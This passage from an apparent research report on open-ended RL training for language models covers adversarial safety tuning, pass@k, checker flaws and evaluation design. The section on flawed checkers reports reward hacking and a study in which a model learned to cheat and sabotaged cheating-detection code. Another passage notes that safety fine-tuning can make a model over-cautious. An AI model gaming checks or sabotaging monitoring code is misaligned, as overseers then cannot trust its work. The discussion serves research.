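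| Unsafe replies to prompts from a new search | 92% | 39% |
| School mathematics | 22.4% | 21.9% |
| General knowledge | 41.2% | 40.5% |
| Helpfulness score | 0.518 | 0.513 |

The fall to 0.3% on held-back prompts shows that the model learned to refuse new prompts of the kind it had trained on. That result alone would have made the problem look nearly solved. The new search is a better test of the model's safety, because a real attacker would also adapt to the changed model. The failure rate under the new search fell by more than half but remained high.

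General ability fell only slightly. Because every fine-tuning example ended in a refusal, the model may also have become over-cautious in ways that averages like these could miss, such as refusing harmless questions about medicines. It is also unclear how much the variety of the prompts mattered, as 1,200 less varied examples might have helped nearly as much.

Samvelyan and colleagues expect that alternating between search and fine-tuning in an open-ended loop would make the model even more robust, but they completed only one round of fine-tuning. KataGo gives a reason to doubt this, because a new adversary beat it even after nine rounds of similar training. But a language model's pretraining data already covers a great deal about harm, which may help the model learn a general principle, whereas KataGo learned only about particular rings of stones.

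### Whether RL adds abilities or sharpens them

Yang Yue and colleagues raised a more basic objection in 2025. They argued that RL mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. Their evidence uses a measure called pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose a model before RL solves each of 80 problems in a set of 100 on 10% of attempts, and never solves the other 20. After RL, it solves each of 60 problems in the set on 90% of attempts, and never solves the other 40.

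| | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Raw model | 8% | 80% |
| After RL | 54% | 60% |

Yue and colleagues found that in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models did better than the raw models when allowed a few attempts, but the raw models overtook them when allowed many. Andrew Zhao, who led the work on *Absolute Zero*, was one of Yue's co-authors.

If the objection holds generally, a loop of generated tasks can't be open-ended for long. The learner would become more reliable at tasks the pretrained model could already sometimes solve, but it would have no successes to learn from on tasks beyond that limit. Sharpening could still reduce the human shortfall, since a user usually wants a correct answer at the first attempt.

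One reply is that allowing many attempts overstates the raw model's ability. Mathematics tests often have short numerical answers, so a model that tries hundreds of times may reach the right one by faulty reasoning. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as successful only if the reasoning was also correct, and found that the trained models kept their advantage by this measure.

Another possibility is that the RL in these studies was too short or too narrow. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for longer and on more varied problems, and reported in 2025 that it solved some kinds of puzzle that the original model never solved, however many attempts it had. RLVE started from a later version of this model and improved it further. This supports claim 4, because variety seems to have helped the model exceed its starting abilities.

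Results from OpenForge RL fit both sides. With the test's own simple harness, RL raised the share of tasks that the model solved in all three attempts from 21.7% to 31.7%. The share solved at least once rose only from 52.1% to 55.9%, as expected if RL mainly sharpens existing skills. In the more complex Codex harness, however, the share solved at least once rose from 35.4% to 51.5%. Three attempts are too few to show that the earlier model could never have solved those tasks, because such a short test would probably miss a skill that appears once in a thousand attempts. The same caution applies to GROW, where the untrained policy never found and killed a witch that started out of sight and the trained one did so half the time.

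### Flawed checkers

All these methods depend on an automatic checker. If the checker accepts a wrong answer, RL rewards the behaviour that produced it, and the model may learn to satisfy the checker instead of doing the task, which is known as reward hacking.

A training loop can make the problem worse by selecting for faulty tasks. Suppose a generator writes an impossible task. If the checker is sound, the learner never passes and the difficulty filter discards the task. If the checker has a loophole that the learner finds in one attempt out of eight, the task looks hard but learnable, so the filter keeps it. Under the rule in *Absolute Zero*, the generator would then receive a reward of 0.875 for writing it. Even a 1% fault rate would put 850 faulty tasks in a set of 85,000.

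Anthropic reported in November 2025 that training on faulty tasks can also cause misbehaviour outside those tasks. Its researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it by RL on real programming tasks they knew were vulnerable. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point began to misbehave in tests unrelated to passing a checker. When asked to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. This resembles the emergent misalignment that follows fine-tuning on insecure code, except that the researchers supplied no examples of bad behaviour for the model to imitate.

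Ordinary safety training afterwards made the model behave well in conversation but not in all agentic tasks. Telling the model in its training instructions that exploiting the checker was acceptable in this exercise worked better. It still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour mostly disappeared, apparently because the model no longer learned to see itself as a rule-breaker.

The researchers set up conditions that favoured cheating, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in normal training. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao and colleagues reported a concern about one of their models, based on Llama, which wrote in its reasoning that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". A single odd passage isn't evidence that the training had changed the model's goals.

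The need for a checker also limits which tasks a loop can use for training. A Python interpreter can confirm that a program returns 9 when given 4, and Minecraft can confirm that a furnace is in the inventory. For browser tasks on real websites, Yu and colleagues had to rely on GPT-4.1 to judge whether the agent had succeeded. Much practical work is even harder to check, because success depends on what a customer wanted or whether an expert finds an argument sound. A loop can generate such tasks as easily as any others, but it can't reliably identify which attempts were good.

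## What evidence would show the gap closing

The language-model studies described so far don't settle claim 4, because none compares fixed and responsive training with equal compute on tests written after training. An experiment that could settle it would start with two copies of one model. One copy would train on a large fixed set of tasks, and the other on tasks that a generator writes in response to that copy's progress. People who haven't seen either training set would then write new tasks for both copies to attempt.

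### Equal starting points and equal compute

If the two copies started from different models, one copy's lead might come from its starting model. *Absolute Zero* has this problem, because its main comparison used two versions of Qwen2.5. Equal compute matters because more training usually helps, whatever the tasks are. The compute budget has to include writing, checking and discarding tasks. If the generator uses a quarter of the budget, the copy trained on its tasks has three quarters left for practice.

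A third copy should train on random variants from the same generator. Without it, the responsive copy's lead over the copy trained on the fixed set could come from either the endless supply of tasks or the way the generator chooses them. A fourth copy could train on the same tasks that the generator wrote for the responsive copy, but in random order. If it did as well as the responsive copy, the variety of the tasks would explain the benefit, rather than their timing.

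Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) came closest to this design in *RLVE*. They used 256 of their 400 hand-written environments for training and 50 others for testing, with 50 problems in each test environment. They trained four small models on the 256 environments in two ways. One method drew problems from a fixed range of difficulty, levels 0 to 20. The other was adaptive, starting with the easiest problems and adding a harder level whenever the model got 90% of the current hardest ones right. Adaptive training consistently led to better results on the unseen environments. It had reached top levels between 0 and 12, depending on the environment, so the fixed range included every level it used, but also many problems that were too hard to learn from.

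They also found a clear case of the "learning wall", in which a model that practised only easy sorting or multiplication problems eventually solved them all and stopped learning.

This is good evidence that adapting difficulty helps, but weaker evidence that inventing new kinds of task does, because the list of environments never changed and the same team wrote the training and test environments to the same principles.

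### Secret tests at several distances

Training on a benchmark's contents or format can raise a system's score above what it would get on unseen data. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's guidance for outside testers, warns of this and suggests keeping questions or answers private. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues also call for an independent party to audit the tasks and results.

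The US standards agency NIST launched a testing programme in July 2026. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that models don't see the test data beforehand. The programme begins with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to Defense One (2026), so it doesn't yet cover agents in unfamiliar environments.

A test can be kept secret and still closely resemble training. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) trained search agents in a fictional world and tested them in a newly generated one that shared no facts with any training data. In a new world of the same size, the agents did as well as in the old one at every level of difficulty. This rules out memorised facts as the explanation, but the agents were answering the same kinds of question with the same search tool.

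The experiment therefore needs tests at several distances from the training tasks. For a model trained on office software, a near test might use a new helpdesk ticket, a middle one an unfamiliar booking program, and a distant one a newly invented board game. Tests at each distance should be about equally hard for people. If the distant tasks were harder, both copies might fail all of them, and the responsive copy's lead would seem to disappear.

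How distant a test is also depends on what each copy was trained on. A board game is a distant test for the fixed-set copy, but not for the responsive copy if its generator produced board games. Someone who knows both training sets should sort the tests before seeing any scores, and count a test as distant only if it is unlike everything in either set.

### The same harness, and people with the same exposure

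A higher score can come from better memory rather than better training, as when GPT-5.6 Sol's score nearly tripled after a change of settings. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a system as a whole, but acknowledge that a model's apparent intelligence then depends on its harness, just as a person might seem more intelligent with a calculator. In this experiment, both copies should use the same harness and have had equal practice in it. Repeating the test in another harness would show whether the lead depends on the harness used.

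Comparing the two copies doesn't require testing people. But if one copy solves 50% of distant tasks and the other 60%, a human score on the same tasks is needed to tell whether the better copy is close to human performance or still far below it.

Burnell and colleagues propose comparing the system with a large, representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, using the same instructions, response format and tools. This suits a comparison with people in general, but Claim 1 is about skilled people, so the experiment also needs experts, who should get as much preparation and as many attempts as the copies.

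*TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in designing experiments, comes close to this. It recruited 24 researchers with relevant experience and paid each to study the field for 4 to 16 hours. They then had the same time, computing power and AI coding assistant as the systems under test, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

*TasteVal* sets a high standard by using the best human attempt at each task. If two experts each solve half the tasks, independently of each other, between them they solve 75%. A single model exactly as good as either expert would then appear to fall 25 points short. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, asks developers to justify any human figure that is neither an average nor the same measure they use for the model. It also asks them to report how many people took part, how they were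 recruited, and how their conditions differed from the model's.

In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), where AI systems build agents for a simulated business user, two people had about four hours to attempt each task. The AI system trailed the better of the two on most tasks. But the people could use Claude Code, so this compares an AI system with people who had AI help. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) used over 800 attempts by experienced professionals. Only 286 of 558 attempts at its longer tasks succeeded, so assuming that experts always succeed would greatly exaggerate AI's shortfall.

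### Opponents, facts, safety and bias

Claim 5 also requires a test with co-players. Ordinary unfamiliar opponents aren't enough, because KataGo beat almost all of them. Once training ends, researchers should freeze both copies and search separately for an opponent that beats each one, using the same amount of computing power for both searches. Otherwise, one copy might look more robust only because researchers had searched less for its weaknesses. They should measure how much searching it takes to find an opponent that wins, say, half the games.

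Testing claim 2 requires separate scores for factual accuracy, safety and bias, since an overall average can rise while one of these gets worse. The factual test should count wrong answers separately from "I don't know". The safety test should include a new search for harmful prompts against each finished copy, because Samvelyan and colleagues found far more failures with a new search than with held-back prompts. The bias test should include questions that imply a person's group without stating it. The International Network's guidance does not cover much of this, including adversarial testing and tests of how a model tends to behave.

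### How many tasks are needed

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of tasks. With one attempt per task, it comes to

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *V* / *d*²

Here *d* is the difference to detect, and *V* is the variance of the difference between the two copies' results on a task. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the copies are equally good. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the power) of detecting a real difference of size *d*.

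Suppose the fixed-set copy solves 50% of distant tasks and the responsive copy 60%. A pass-or-fail result with success rate *p* has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). If the copies attempt different tasks, their variances add, so *V* = 0.25 + 0.24 = 0.49 and

*n* = 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01 ≈ 385

Many textbooks use a slightly different formula that gives 388, so each copy needs roughly 390 tasks, or 780 in all.

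Giving both copies the same tasks lowers the number, because some tasks are hard for both and others are easy for both. The results might be as follows.

| | Fixed-set copy succeeds | Fixed-set copy fails |
|---|---|---|
| Responsive copy succeeds | 42% | 18% |
| Responsive copy fails | 8% | 32% |

The success rates are still 50% and 60%, but one copy succeeds where the other fails on only 26% of tasks. The variance is now that share minus the squared difference in success rates, 0.26 − 0.01 = 0.25, and *n* falls to 196. About 200 shared tasks can therefore replace 780 separate ones. If the copies' successes were unrelated, their results would differ on half the tasks, and the comparison would need about 390 shared tasks.

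For results of this kind, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks on which the copies differ. With 200 tasks, the responsive copy would win about 36 and lose 16, giving a test statistic of (36 − 16)² / (36 + 16) = 7.7, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

Running each task several times also makes smaller differences detectable, because it reduces the effect of luck on each result. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one attempt per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to 7.5. However, more attempts can't correct for an unlucky choice of tasks.

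Showing that the lead grows with distance takes more tasks than showing that it exists, because it means comparing two leads, each with its own error, and their variances add. If the lead is 10 points larger on distant tasks than on near ones, detecting the increase takes about 390 shared tasks at each distance.

All these figures assume independent tasks. In Miller's example of a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the true standard error was about three times the usual estimate, so the questions were only as informative as about 1,000 independent ones. Similarly, the 2,500 test problems in *RLVE* come from just 50 environments, so they measure performance on unseen environments much less precisely than 2,500 independent problems would. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* limits the influence of large families of related tasks by dividing each task's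 weight by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts four times as much as a single task.

The experiment needs several training runs of each method, because results also vary between runs. Testing one model from each method on thousands of tasks could show that one model is better than the other, but the difference might come from a lucky run rather than the method.

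Published results often fall short of these standards. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical standard errors are 40 to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026) re-analysed a public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant. To measure uncertainty better, NIST tested a statistical model on results from 22 language models. The statistical model also estimates each question's difficulty, which could help match tests at different distances.

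### What each result would mean

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The responsive copy's lead grows with distance from training | Supports claim 4 |
| It leads only near the training tasks | Wider coverage, not better generalisation |
| It has no lead at equal compute | Counts against claim 4 |
| It beats the fixed-set copy but not the one trained on random variants | An endless supply helps, but responding to progress adds little |
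| It is more skilled but makes as many errors of fact or bias | Counts against claim 2 |
| It copes with strangers but not with opponents found by search | Claim 5 holds only for ordinary co-players |

A statistically insignificant lead is not enough to show that there is no lead. With 200 shared tasks, the margin of error is about 7 points either way, so equal scores would still be consistent with a modest but useful lead. Samvelyan could also blame a failure on a poor generator. To limit this excuse, supporters and critics should agree on the generator before training starts. A failure would also be stronger evidence if it occurred with several generators.

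The most informative errors for claim 2 are those that more varied training shouldn't fix, such as mistakes about obscure birthdays. If a model made fewer of these mistakes without refusing to answer more often, the claim would be stronger than the earlier analysis of causes suggests.

### Scores against the number of environments

Researchers would need to plot scores on distant tasks against the number and variety of training environments, because a single comparison can't show whether a larger fixed set would have caught up with responsive training. If scores from fixed sets levelled off below the human score while scores from responsive training kept rising, claims 3 and 4 would both gain strong support. If the two curves stayed together, developers could build larger fixed sets instead of using responsive training.

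Researchers have begun to measure how performance in unseen environments changes with the number of training environments, using fixed sets. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* found that training in just one environment raised scores in unseen ones by about 3.4 points on average. Zeng and colleagues trained four models on 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, and each larger collection gave all four better results on 50 unseen ones. One environment could already generate unlimited problems, so the improvement came from having more kinds of problem. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that more tasks in one world don't in general prepare an agent to adapt to others.

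The most detailed measurements come from He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They fitted curves of the form

*L* = *K* × *D*^(−α) + *L*∞

where *L* is minus the natural logarithm of the success rate, *D* is the amount of one kind of variety, *K* is a constant, and *L*∞ is the loss that remains however large *D* becomes. A larger α means faster improvement. The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter model in mathematics and programming.

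| What doubles | α | Reduction in the removable loss |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | 25% |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 16% |
| Attempts at each task | 0.11 | 7% |

Suppose a model succeeds 50% of the time and could reach 80% with unlimited environments. With α at 0.41, doubling the environments three times would raise its success rate to about 56%, then 61%, then 65%. He and colleagues kept the number of attempts and training updates the same, so adding environments or tasks did not increase the amount of practice. With few environments, adding tasks barely helped.

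In the other domains, α was 0.44 for new worlds, such as a different app or code repository, and 0.28 for new structure, such as different tools in the same world. It was only 0.07 for new content within a familiar setup.

He and colleagues claim only that the ranking of these values is reliable, not the values themselves. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and the web tests used new tasks but not new sites. The study also does not establish the order in which a model should train on its tasks. That order is the part of claim 4 that distinguishes responsive training from training on a large fixed set.

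In other curves, the gains shrink as the number of environments grows. In *Agent-World* (2026), going from no generated environments to about 2,000 raised the average score on four public tool-use tests from 18.4% to 38.5%, with slower improvement after 500. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports diminishing returns from 50 to 75 to 85 environments, but the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so a smaller gain was to be expected. *CUA-Gym* (2026) found that variety helped computer-use agents even with the total amount of data fixed, though its models learned by imitation, not RL.

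*Agent-World* also tried a loop in which a second agent diagnosed the model's weaknesses and generated tasks to address them. On a database test, a 14-billion-parameter model's score rose from 29.5% to 36.3% after one round and 38.1% after two. These figures compare the model with its earlier self, so some of the gain may come from extra training that a fixed set of tasks could also have provided.

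### When the test becomes a target

The experiment is most informative the first time. Once the tests are public, developers can train on similar tasks, as some may have done for ARC-AGI-3, so the test tasks are no longer far from the training tasks. Keeping the tests secret slows this but can't stop it, because developers can still use the format, sample questions and published scores to decide what to train on.

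New authors could write a fresh set of tests for each round and publish the old one. But each round would need new human baselines, and scores might rise only because the new tests were easier. Testing an unchanged reference model in every round would help detect this.

Earlier exposure to similar tasks distorts a comparison between copies of one model less than it distorts a leaderboard, because it helps every copy. It can still hide a real difference between training methods, because neither can add much if the starting model has already practised the kind of task in the test. Researchers could check for this in an open model with published training data, but that model would probably be weaker than the leading commercial models, and the result might not apply to them. The companies that own those models could run the experiment themselves, but outsiders would need access to the training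 records to trust the result.
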